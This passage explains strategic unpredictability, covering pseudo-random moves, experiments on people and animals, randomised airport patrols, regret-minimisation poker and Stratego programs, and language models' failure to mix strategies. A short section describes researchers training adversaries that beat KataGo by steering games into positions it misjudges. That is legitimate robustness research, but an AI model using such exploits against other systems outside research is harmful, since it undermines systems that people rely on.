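After this reply, Scriven can conclude only that every predictor could meet an avoider it cannot predict. A player can then use calculation to avoid prediction only if it has more computing power than its opponent, as in Gibbard's contest between the two jumping robots. A quantum randomiser protects the weaker player as well, although Lewis and Richardson note that it makes the avoider no harder to predict than the randomiser itself.

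### Pseudo-random moves

Most computer programs that "randomise" start with a number called the seed and repeatedly apply a fixed rule to produce a sequence that looks random. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from the seed 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on. If Even shows heads whenever the number is 8 or more, the first eight moves are tails, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads.

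Over sixteen rounds this produces exactly eight heads in no obvious order. But anyone who has the rule and the seed can calculate every move in advance. An opponent who has only the rule can try all sixteen possible seeds, and any five successive moves are enough to identify the right one. Practical generators use far larger numbers, so trying every seed may take too long, but anyone who has the seed can still predict all of the output.

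Whether such moves count as random depends on what "random" means. In *Randomness is Unpredictability*, the philosopher Antony Eagle proposes that randomness is a special case of the unpredictability of a process, which he takes to depend on what somebody can know. On such a view, Even's moves may be random for Odd but not for the programmer.

### Surprising moves and an expected win

A player can also be unpredictable by being better than their opponent. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. So a weaker player cannot foresee all of a stronger player's moves, even though the stronger player has a good reason for each one and isn't trying to hide anything.

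The weaker player can still predict who will win. Yudkowsky, a weak chess player by his own account, illustrated this with an imaginary machine that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's possible moves in the same position. He would give low probabilities to moves that looked suicidal, but could not rule them all out, because Kasparov might have seen something he had missed. His forecast of each move is therefore the same whether he is facing the machine or Kasparov, but he would expect to beat the machine easily and lose to Kasparov.

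Kasparov and the machine differ in when they make unlikely moves. Suppose that in every position Yudkowsky gives a total probability of 10 per cent to moves that look like blunders. Kasparov makes such a move only when it is actually good. The machine makes one in a tenth of all positions, whether or not it is good, and has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of getting through forty moves without one. Yudkowsky's probabilities can be accurate on average for Kasparov without capturing how his choice of these moves depends on the position. A surprising move is therefore a bad sign for the opponent if Kasparov makes it, but a good one if the machine does.

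One reader objected that an opponent who picks legal moves at random also has a predictable result. You can't predict their next move, but you can be fairly sure that you will win, and you become surer as their moves look more foolish. The objection is correct, so unpredictable moves with a predictable outcome are not enough to identify a skilled player.

Kasparov wins because he is trying to, whereas the random player loses because the opponent is trying to win and meets no effective resistance. If two random players face each other, the result is no longer predictable, but Kasparov would beat a random player as surely as he would beat Yudkowsky. If Kasparov wanted to lose, he would start losing, while the random player's results would stay the same whatever goal one attributed to it.

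Skill does not always make moves unpredictable. Yudkowsky notes that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough for a person to play perfectly too. An AI system may also surprise people who are more competent than it is, by searching among possibilities that people rarely consider.

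## How people and animals behave when being predicted costs them

The theory describes how ideal players keep their moves unpredictable. Real players have limited memory and attention, and few have ever calculated how often to make each move. Experimenters can give them a goal by paying for wins, then test whether they are harder to predict when an opponent can profit from predicting them than when no opponent can. If players are equally erratic in both cases, they are not being erratic in order to win.

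Behaviour varies a good deal even without an opponent. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, analysed records of people and rats deciding when to leave a dwindling resource and look for another. Theories of optimal foraging specify a definite moment to leave, but actual leaving times vary considerably, and Scholey et al. attribute this to randomness in the choice itself. Randomness in a competitive game therefore does not by itself indicate a purpose, and a change in the amount of randomness when the opponent or the payoffs change is better evidence.

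### O'Neill's card game

*What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (Levitt, List and Reiley, 2009) quotes the game theorist Barry O'Neill's remark that laboratory tests of mixed strategies had almost ceased by the mid-1960s because the theory had received so little support. O'Neill published a better test in 1987. Earlier experimenters had assumed that people value money in proportion to its amount. In O'Neill's game a player could only win a nickel or nothing, so the equilibrium was the same for anyone who preferred winning to losing.

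Each of the two players shows an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player wins if both show jokers or if they show different number cards. Otherwise, the second player wins. In equilibrium, both show the joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2. The first player then wins 40 per cent of the time with any card, since a joker wins against a joker and each number card wins against the other two.

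O'Neill had 25 pairs of people play 105 rounds each, and on average they came close to the equilibrium. According to the figures in Walker and Wooders (2001), *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, people in the first role showed the joker in 36 per cent of rounds and people in the second role in 43 per cent. But individual players varied widely, with one showing it in 16 per cent of rounds and another in 72 per cent.

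The theory also requires successive moves to be independent, and the players did worse at this. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed O'Neill's data and found strong evidence that players' choices depended on their own earlier choices. Several players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. No players moved closer to equilibrium as they gained experience.

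Walker and Wooders checked independence by counting runs, which are unbroken strings of the same choice. The sequence left, left, right, left has three runs, and switching more often produces more runs. If all 50 players had chosen independently in each round, about 2.5 would have failed the test by chance, but 15 failed, 13 of them because they switched between the joker and the number cards too often. An opponent who noticed this could have predicted that a joker was less likely right after another joker.

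These players may still have been trying hard to win. Brown and Rosenthal take the players' responses to past moves by their opponents as a sign that they did not believe their opponents were playing the equilibrium. If so, the players had good reason to look for patterns to exploit instead of mixing in the equilibrium proportions.

Another explanation is that people intend to mix correctly but can't produce a random sequence. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis*, tested this by having players of O'Neill's game reveal the mixes they intended to use. The intended mixes also differed from the equilibrium, so poor randomising can explain only part of the failure.

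### The test of equal success rates

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know the payoffs, so they can't calculate the equilibrium. They can test the indifference property instead. If the opponent mixes correctly, every move a player uses should succeed equally often, just as the kicker in the penalty game scores at the same rate on both sides. This test requires recording only which move the player made and whether it worked.

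Walker and Wooders applied this test to tennis. Nearly every first serve goes to one side of the service court or the other, and the receiver has to guess which. Their invented example gives the server's chance of eventually winning the point:

| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| **Serve right** | 0.73 | 0.49 |

In equilibrium, the receiver guesses left two-thirds of the time, and the server wins 65 per cent of points whether they serve left or right. If the receiver instead guessed left half the time, the server would win 68.5 per cent of points after serving left and 61 per cent after serving right, and an observer could detect the receiver's mistake from that difference.

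The test is less informative about the server. In this example the server should go left on about 53 per cent of points, but a server who went left on 80 per cent would still win 65 per cent on each side if the receiver kept guessing left two-thirds of the time. The server's error would show up in the receiver's results if they were sorted by guess, but nobody can sort them that way because the guesses can't be seen. The server's own win rates would change only once the receiver noticed the error and began to guess left more often.

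### Serves at Wimbledon and elsewhere

Walker and Wooders used videotapes of ten matches between leading players, from Wimbledon in 1974 to the US Open in 1997. They chose long, important matches between opponents who knew each other's game. The chance of winning a point depends on who is serving and from which side of the court, so they divided each match into four series of points and tested 40 series in all.

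Pete Sampras, serving from one side of the court against Andre Agassi in 1995, won 20 of 33 points when he served left and 22 of 26 when he served right. If the direction had made no difference, he would have won about 23.5 and 18.5. Chance would produce a gap this large about four times in a hundred. Of the 40 series, only this one failed the test at the usual 5 per cent level. Even if everyone played the equilibrium, chance would produce two failures on average. Over all 3,026 serves, the servers won 64 per cent of points when serving left and 65 per cent when serving right.

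Walker and Wooders ran the same tests on O'Neill's players, comparing the joker with the number cards.

| | Tennis serves | O'Neill's card game |
|---|---|---|
| Series tested | 40 | 50 |
| Series with unequal success rates | 1 (2 expected by chance) | 10 (2.5 expected) |
| Series with dependent choices | 5 (2 expected) | 15 (2.5 expected) |

Some of this difference could arise because the test misses small errors. Walker and Wooders calculated that if every receiver had guessed left half the time instead of two-thirds, the combined test on all 40 series would have detected it with probability 0.58. It would have detected a drop to 40 per cent almost every time. The errors it tends to miss also help the server little, since a receiver who guesses left half the time raises the server's best winning rate only from 65 to 68.5 per cent.

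Like O'Neill's players, the tennis players switched too often for their choices to be independent, though the excess was smaller. In one series from the 1987 Australian Open, Stefan Edberg served 47 times to the left and 22 times to the right. Independent choices would have produced about 31 runs of serves to the same side, but he had 40. If every serve had been chosen independently, the 40 series taken together would deviate this much only about once in a thousand times.

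The greater importance of some points can't justify this pattern. Walker and Wooders had already proved that in a match of this kind, equilibrium requires a player to treat each point as if it were the only one. Earlier serves shouldn't affect the player's choice, and neither should the score unless it changes the chances of winning the point.

Levitt and colleagues report that a broader study of tennis, by Hsu and others in 2007, fitted the theory better: players' different options had similar success rates, and each choice was independent of the previous ones. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders later examined a far larger set of professional serves. Success rates followed the theory very closely for men and somewhat less closely for women. Higher-ranked players followed it more closely than lower-ranked ones.

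Penalty kicks provide a similar test. Because the keeper's dive is visible, researchers can compare the keeper's results after diving left and right as well as the kicker's. Studies by Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose in 2002 and by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta in 2003 both found equal success rates across the players' choices and no dependence between successive choices. Kickers may find it easier than servers to keep their choices independent, because they usually wait much longer between attempts.

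These athletes clearly want to win, and the studies show that their opponents leave them little to gain by favouring one side. But the records don't show why a player chose a particular side. As in purification, a server who chose each side for a definite reason that the receiver couldn't see might pass both tests without randomising. Walker and Wooders suggest that players may recognise the right mix only subconsciously, and that opponents punish any large departure from it. Such competition could keep success rates equal even if players never thought about proportions.

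### Professionals in the laboratory

If athletes have a general skill at being unpredictable, they should also play O'Neill's game well. In 2007, Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers played it almost perfectly, making each choice in the right proportion and independently of earlier rounds.

Levitt and colleagues repeated the test with 46 students, a group of expert bridge players, 130 poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker, and 32 people, nearly all of them professional footballers, from three American clubs. Bridge players have almost no use for mixed strategies in their game, whereas poker players need them constantly. The poker players were also skilled, reporting average earnings of about $120,000 in the previous year. Some participants played O'Neill's game, and others played a simpler game with two moves, in which each player should choose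 one move two-thirds of the time.

None of the groups came close to equilibrium, and the poker players did no better than the students. Some of the poker players faced a computer that used the equilibrium mix for 15 rounds. It then increasingly played the best response to its forecast of the player's next move, which it based on up to three earlier moves by each side. The instructions warned that the computer would take advantage of any departure from correct play, but the players still departed from it.

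Levitt and colleagues think the professionals could not transfer their skill to an unfamiliar setting. When they asked the footballers about the card game afterwards, none mentioned penalty kicks unprompted, and many saw little connection even when asked about it directly. This explanation also fits the poker players, but it does not explain why the footballers in the 2007 experiment succeeded.

The poker players had a clear goal, a reason to be unpredictable and long practice at it, yet they were still exploitable. They probably wanted to win in the hotel suite as much as at a poker table, but lacked the means to pursue that goal there. An observer who judged purpose by how closely behaviour matches the equilibrium would wrongly conclude that they cared less about winning in the suite.

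### Chimpanzees and a change in the payoffs

Varying the payoffs is a more demanding test, because the theory predicts a change that players would be unlikely to make by simply following their own rewards. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), pairs of chimpanzees chose left or right on touch screens. One animal, the matcher, won food if the choices were the same, and the other, the mismatcher, won if they differed. Neither knew the other's payoffs at the start.

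Across three games, the experimenters changed only what the matcher could win. Suppose a match on the left earns the matcher three times as much as a match on the right. If the mismatcher chose both sides equally often, the matcher would do best to go left every time. The mismatcher can keep the matcher from gaining by favouring one side only by choosing right three times in four. Changing the matcher's rewards should therefore change how the mismatcher plays, while the matcher should still choose each side half the time.

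The theory predicted that the mismatchers would choose right in 50, 75 and 80 per cent of rounds in the three games, and they did so in 50, 73 and 79 per cent. The matchers chose right in close to half of rounds. In the one game that people also played, the chimpanzees missed the predicted proportions by an average of 2 percentage points, while two groups of people, in Japan and in the Guinean village of Bossou, missed them by about 13. The chimpanzees played many more rounds than the people, but they were also closer to the predictions when Martin and colleagues compared only the first 400.

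Although the chimpanzees mixed their moves in accurate proportions, their individual moves were easier to predict than the people's. Martin and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each choice from the opponent's recent moves and the player's role. Its predictions were better for the chimpanzees, who responded more strongly to what their opponents had just done. An opponent using this model could have exploited the chimpanzees more easily than the people.

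The strong responses may also explain the accurate proportions. When the matcher drifts to the left, the mismatcher starts winning on the right and moves there, which gives the matcher less reason to go left. Two animals that each chase food this way can stay near the equilibrium without either trying to be unpredictable. Martin and colleagues also suggest that people may have partly lost a talent for competition and for remembering patterns as they evolved language and cooperation, while chimpanzees kept it.

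The comparison between species has several weaknesses, including that the chimpanzee pairs were mothers and their offspring, while the people were strangers to each other. Martin and colleagues also left a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions out of the analysis of predictability because the animals chose one side almost regardless of what happened. The shift in the mismatchers' proportions doesn't depend on this comparison. The shift is good evidence that the chimpanzees were pursuing the food, but weaker evidence that they were hiding their moves.

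### Opponents that learn an animal's habits

In other experiments the opponent is a program, so the researchers can control how well it predicts. Lee, Conroy and colleagues (2004), in *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game*, trained monkeys to play matching pennies against a computer by looking at one of two targets. Successive programs exploited more of the animals' past behaviour. According to Seo and Lee (2008), in *Cortical mechanisms for reinforcement learning in competitive games*, monkeys in such games depart from optimal play in systematic ways that a simple learning rule explains well. Such rules favour recently rewarded choices.

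A program can exploit that habit. In a later experiment, described in the Yale Daily News, Hyojung Seo and her colleagues had monkeys play for tokens against a computer designed to exploit the way they learned from rewards. The monkeys' usual way of learning then worked less well, but over time they won more by departing from it and countering the computer's strategy.

Scriven thought that outguessing the predictor in this way was better than tossing a coin, but as Lewis and Richardson argued, it can fail against an opponent with more computing power. An animal that can't outguess its opponent could still protect itself by choosing at random.

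Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, tested whether rats choose randomly when predictable choices go unrewarded. A rat chose between two holes in a wall and could receive a reward only if a program failed to predict its choice. Purely random choice would earn a reward on half the trials against any program. Alla Karpova, a member of the research team, said in a Howard Hughes Medical Institute news release that they wanted to push the need for unpredictability "to its extreme".

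Three programs tried to predict which hole a rat would choose. The weakest looked for a bias towards one hole after particular recent choices and rewards, but acted only on large biases. The second also acted on small ones, and the third combined many weak patterns into a single strong prediction. In their first session against the weakest program, the rats earned rewards on 41.6 per cent of trials. Some later reached 60 per cent, more than random choice could be expected to earn, so they must have learned to outguess the program.

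The rats' choices became more variable as the programs improved. Tervo and colleagues replayed the choices rats had made against the weakest program and found that the same choices would have earned rewards on only 34.4 per cent of trials against the second program and 30.6 per cent against the third. But the choices of rats that faced the stronger programs contained fewer patterns, so these rats earned about as much in their first session as those that faced the weakest program. With more experience, they earned rewards on about 48 per cent of trials against the strongest program.

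These rats might still have been outguessing their opponent by some complicated method. To find out, the researchers secretly changed the task so that the sequence left, left, right always earned a reward. Repeating it perfectly would bring a reward on a third of trials, compared with about 16 per cent for random choice. Rats that had faced the second program discovered the sequence and were rewarded on almost 24 per cent of trials by the third session, but those that had faced the strongest program were rewarded on only 14.5 per cent.

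The rats that had faced the strongest program responded by choosing almost at random, and they kept doing so for at least three sessions after the contest ended, though it no longer helped them. They had stopped learning from their rewards, which protected them against a strong predictor but made them miss an easy gain afterwards.

Tervo and colleagues also found a mechanism behind the change. They used a drug to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals use past experience. Rats facing the strongest program behaved as before, which suggests that they were no longer relying on this region. Against the second program, the drug raised the rats' earnings from 44.5 to 47.6 per cent, apparently because their attempts to outguess that program had been leaving patterns it could exploit.

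The region receives noradrenaline, a chemical messenger, from a cell group in the brainstem. When the researchers reduced this input in rats that had faced the strongest program, the animals learned the hidden sequence normally. When they increased it in rats that had faced the second program, the animals failed to learn. A rat's brain can turn the variability up and down, so it is more than a general clumsiness in making choices.

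It is less clear whether the rats choose at random to avoid prediction or because they have given up on a task in which nothing they learn seems to help. Both explanations predict random choice against the strongest program and fit the rats' failure to notice the hidden sequence. The experiment also cannot establish that the choices were truly random. Tervo and colleagues note that 48 per cent is reliably below the 50 per cent that unbiased random choice would earn, and that no experiment could distinguish a truly random process from a good imitation.

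### Random choices after a loss

People also choose more randomly when they are losing, even if the opponent is not trying to predict them. Kikumoto and Mayr (2019), in *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, had students play a version of matching pennies as a fox or a rabbit. The fox won if their choices matched, and the rabbit won if they differed. In most of the experiments, the opponent was a program that switched between the two choices at a fixed rate, such as on 20 or 80 per cent of rounds, regardless of what the student did.

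Such an opponent is easy to exploit. If you are the fox and the rabbit switches 80 per cent of the time, you should switch after a win, because the rabbit will probably move, and stay after a loss, because the rabbit will probably come to you. This rule would win 80 per cent of rounds, compared with half for choosing at random. Hiding your moves brings no benefit, since the program doesn't use them.

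After a win, the students followed the first part of the rule fairly well, switching more often against opponents who switched more. After a loss, they paid much less attention to the opponent's habits and switched about half the time. Giving them one second between rounds instead of 0.3 seconds made no difference, so they weren't simply short of time. They also didn't make consistently more mistakes in carrying out their choices, as they might have if losing had just distracted them.

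The pattern appeared again when 94 students played each other in pairs. The opponent's habits influenced their choices less overall, and hardly at all after a loss. Against both programs and people, the students least inclined to abandon what they knew after a loss won more often. In a further experiment, Kikumoto and Mayr recorded electrical activity over the front of the brain. This activity carried information about the opponent's strategy after wins, but after losses the information largely faded within about 0.4 seconds.

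In *New study looks at how athletes 'psych out' opponents*, a University of Oregon news article republished by AAU, Ulrich Mayr says that "in most cases people are bad at randomness" because memory exists to exploit regularities. He thinks people can sometimes choose randomly because they briefly stop using what they remember. He and Kikumoto say that the effect of losing is an irrational bias when considered by itself, but suggest that it may be a safe default against a stronger opponent.

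Losing seems to trigger random play in these experiments, and players who are being predicted often lose, but players can also lose for other reasons. Becoming random after a loss protects a player against an opponent who has found a pattern, but it wastes an advantage when the loss was bad luck, as it was against the simple programs. People and rats therefore become less predictable when it helps them, but sometimes also when it doesn't. An observer can't infer from a burst of random choices that the player has identified a threat and is responding to it.

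### Randomised airport patrols

Some organisations randomise on purpose and record their reasons. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use ARMOR, a program developed at the University of Southern California, to randomise the schedules of road checkpoints and dog patrols. The police can't guard every place at all times, and an attacker may watch them for weeks before choosing where to strike. ARMOR is therefore designed for an attacker who learns how often the police visit each place but not where they will be on a particular day.

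Suppose an airport has two entrance roads and enough police for one checkpoint, which stops any attack on its road. An unstopped attack would do 3 units of damage through the main road and 1 through the side road. If the police guard the main road with probability p and the side road otherwise, the expected damage is 3(1 − p) from an attack through the main road and p from one through the side road. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at p = 3/4, and the expected damage is then 0.75 whichever road the attacker chooses. Always guarding the main road would allow 1 unit of damage through the side road, and choosing by a fair coin toss would allow an average of 1.5 through the main road.

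An outsider who saw only the checkpoint's daily positions would find a bias towards the main road and no other pattern. The police guard the main road more often because an attack there would be worse, and they draw the position afresh each day so that an attacker can't find a safe time. They don't need to be good at randomising, because a computer makes the draws.

The schedule's purpose is already known, whereas researchers have to infer the purposes of rats and chimpanzees from their behaviour. Finding out whether the schedule works is much harder. The test of equal success rates would require many attacks on each road, and attacks on airports are too rare for that. A long period without an attack might mean that the patrols deter attackers, or that nobody was planning one.

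## Trained game-playing systems

The designers of the airport schedule specified the possible attacks and the damage each would do, and a computer solved for the best probabilities. Poker and many board games have too many situations to be solved directly like this. The programs that now beat the best human players at such games found their probabilities by playing against copies of themselves, often many millions of times, and making small corrections.

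### Regret matching

One simple rule for making these corrections is regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain it with a game of rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round. After each round, the player works out what every move would have earned against the opponent's actual move and subtracts what they really earned. The difference is the player's regret for that move. The player keeps a running total R(a) for each move a, and in the next round plays a with probability

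σ(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ_b R⁺(b),

where R⁺(a) is R(a) if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If no total is positive, the player makes every move equally likely.

Suppose the player shows rock and loses a dollar to paper. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round the player shows paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The table continues the example for two more rounds. Each triple lists the figures for rock, paper and scissors in that order.

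| Round | Player | Opponent | New regrets | Totals | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The player has lost all three rounds. But the opponent has played each move once, so repeating any one move would have broken even, and the player has no reason to favour one move over another.

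### The average strategy and the latest one

Regret matching is risky against a live opponent. Neller and Lanctot point out that an opponent who knows the rule can calculate the same probabilities and exploit any bias before the accumulated regrets correct it. Programmers therefore use the rule in self-play, where two copies of a program play each other before the real contest. They then use the average of all the strategies from self-play rather than the final one.

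The players' average strategies are worth keeping because of a theorem about regret. A player's average regret is how much more the player would have earned per round by playing the best single move throughout the run. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regrets are below a small number ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from their average strategy while the other keeps to theirs.

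To see why, let w be the first player's average payoff over the run. Expected payoffs are weighted averages, so a move's average result against the opponent's successive strategies equals its result against the opponent's average strategy. The first player's regret is below ε, so no move earns more than w + ε against the second player's average strategy. By the same reasoning, the second player cannot reduce the first player's payoff below w − ε when the first player uses its average strategy. The value of the game lies between w − ε and w + ε, so each average strategy guarantees its player a result within 2ε of the value.

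This argument does not apply to the latest strategy, which may never settle. Suppose both copies start by playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and calculate their regrets from expected payoffs instead of single draws. Paper does best against this mix, so both switch to paper. Scissors then does best, followed by rock.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
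| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Average of rounds 1 to 12 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Anyone who stopped training at round 8 and used the latest strategy would play rock every time. The average strategy up to that round is already much closer to playing each move one third of the time. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) proves that from any uneven start of this kind, the latest strategy never converges, while the average approaches the equilibrium. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a similar result for another large family of learning rules. When two such learners play a zero-sum game, they almost always return close to their starting point repeatedly.

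Storing an average takes a lot of memory in a large game because it requires a second copy of the whole strategy. Researchers have therefore looked for rules whose latest strategy converges as well as the average. Cai (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games*, found that the latest strategy of several common variants fails to converge even in a game with three moves a side, but that smoothed versions do converge. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, studied a rule that scales its steps by the size of the accumulated regrets and proved that its latest strategy converges to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game that can be written as a table of payoffs.

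### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A poker player makes decisions at so many points that there are far too many complete plans to keep a regret total for each. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues solved this problem in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* by running regret matching separately at every information set. An information set is a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart, such as all the deals that give them the same cards, after the same bets.

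Their method is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. For an information set I and a move a, the running total after T rounds is

R(I, a) = Σₜ wₜ(I) × [uₜ(I, a) − uₜ(I)], for t = 1 to T.

Here uₜ(I, a) is the expected payoff of making move a at I and otherwise following the current strategies, and uₜ(I) is the expected payoff of following them at I as well. The weight wₜ(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to I if the player did everything possible to get there. The program turns these totals into probabilities with the same formula as before. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets, so the program can limit overall regret by reducing the regret at each set. Their upper limit on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds,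 so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds.

In the bluffing game from the theory of zero-sum games, the pot is 1, the bet is 1, and the bettor has a winning hand half the time. The game has three information sets: the bettor with a winner, the bettor with a loser, and the opponent facing a bet. Every probability starts at one half. In the first round, betting a winner earns more than checking it, bluffing earns the same as checking, and calling earns more than folding because half the bets are bluffs. So in the second round the bettor bets every winner and still bluffs with half the losers, while the opponent calls every bet.

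Each bluff now loses 1, and in round 3 the bettor stops bluffing. With no bluffs left to catch, the opponent calls only a quarter of bets in round 4 and none in round 5. This makes bluffing profitable again, and by round 7 the bettor bluffs with two-thirds of losing hands. The strategies continue to swing, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which the bettor bluffs with half the losing hands and the opponent calls half the bets. The program bluffs because bluffing is sometimes profitable, although it contains no instruction to deceive.

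Zinkevich and colleagues applied counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) to two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and almost 10¹⁸ game states. They grouped similar cards to reduce the game to about 1.6 trillion states, then ran two billion rounds in under 14 days on four processors. In the simplified game, the best possible opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, compared with 750 thousandths against a player who always folds. In the full game, an opponent might win more by exploiting differences between cards that the program treats as the same.

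### Libratus and Pluribus

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, is a much larger game. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, describes Libratus, a program that computes a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and works out finer details during play. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading professionals at a casino in Pittsburgh. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, or almost $15 a hand. It also beat each of the four individually.

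In 2019, Brown and Sandholm introduced Pluribus, which played six-player poker. In the main test, it played against five professionals at a time over 12 days and 10,000 hands, and won. With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player any result regardless of how the others play, so the evidence for Pluribus is its record against people.

### Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. An opponent sees where the pieces stand but not what they are. In chess, a program can choose the move that leads to the best position. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a game with hidden information, the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done in other situations. A bold advance by a weak piece frightens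 the opponent only if the player also advances strong pieces that way.

DeepNash, a system from the AI company DeepMind, learned Stratego entirely by self-play. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues designed its training to prevent cycling, as they describe in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They changed the rewards to penalise straying from a reference strategy, trained until play settled, and then made the settled strategy the new reference. They illustrated the method with matching pennies. The first reference strategy showed heads 99.9 per cent of the time, and play settled with one player showing heads 89.6 per cent of the time and the other 26.3 per cent. Repeating the procedure moves both players towards showing heads half the time.

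In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked Stratego matches over two weeks on Gravon, an online platform with many of the strongest human players. It won 42 and reached third place in both the annual and all-time rankings. Nobody could calculate how exploitable it was, because finding the best response to a Stratego strategy would take far too much computation.

Sokota and colleagues later built Ataraxos, which they first reported in *Superhuman AI for Stratego* (November 2025). It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, whom some consider the best Stratego player ever, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could look for weaknesses and use them in later games. The researchers also paid him extra for wins and draws. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. It cost a few thousand dollars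 to train.

The training of Ataraxos depended on keeping the right amount of randomness. The researchers penalised the part of the system that chooses moves for departing from a random policy. The penalty was strong at first, and they gradually reduced both it and the size of the corrections to the policy. This damped the cycles well enough that they did not have to average strategies. When they relaxed the penalty too quickly, the policy improved fast at first, but its entropy (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) collapsed. It then stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. Relaxing the penalty too slowly left the play underdeveloped.

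In competition, Ataraxos uses search to adjust its move probabilities for the current position, but it still draws each move at random. Sokota and colleagues note that strong Stratego play requires so much randomising that good players beat top players more often than in chess. Even so, Ataraxos clearly beat Niemeijer overall.

### AlphaZero and the Go adversaries

Random moves can also be useful for training alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. During training, AlphaZero chooses some of its moves at random so that it meets a variety of positions and learns to evaluate them. When it needs to play its best, it picks the move its search ranks highest. All three games have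 perfect information, so an optimal player never needs to be unpredictable.

That theorem's guarantee holds only for a player who plays optimally. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversaries won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat them. The adversaries won by steering the game into unusual positions that KataGo badly misjudged.

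KataGo's main fault was that it evaluated the positions wrongly, so choosing at random among the moves it rated highly would not remove the weakness, though it might make such an attack harder to repeat move for move. A poker player who never bluffs has a different problem, because each of their moves may be sensible by itself but they make them in the wrong proportions.

### Can language models mix?

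A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. Despite this randomness, when Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, gave models an asymmetric version of matching pennies, the models could work out the correct strategy but failed to carry it out.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model played many single rounds, each in a new conversation, so that Foster could measure how often it chose each move. As in the chimpanzee experiments, he changed only what the matcher could win. A match on the first move paid the matcher two, four or eight times a base prize. In equilibrium, the matcher should choose the first move half the time in all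 three cases, while the mismatcher should choose it in a half, a quarter and an eighth of games respectively.

When the prize was eight times the base, all six models chose the first move in at least 95 per cent of their games as the matcher. They were allowed to reason before answering, and many found the right mix of moves. Foster read a random sample of replies, including 16 from Gemma 4. In all 16, the model calculated the equilibrium and then gave a reason to choose one move, in one case writing "But since I have to pick one".

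This is a defensible answer in a single game, since a player who expects the equilibrium mix may pick either move. But separate copies of the model tend to break the tie the same way, so an opponent who has seen enough of their choices can predict the next one. Human subjects in an earlier experiment chose the high prize just as often, in 96 per cent of cases. The chimpanzee matchers stayed near one half, but they played many rounds and could learn from the results.

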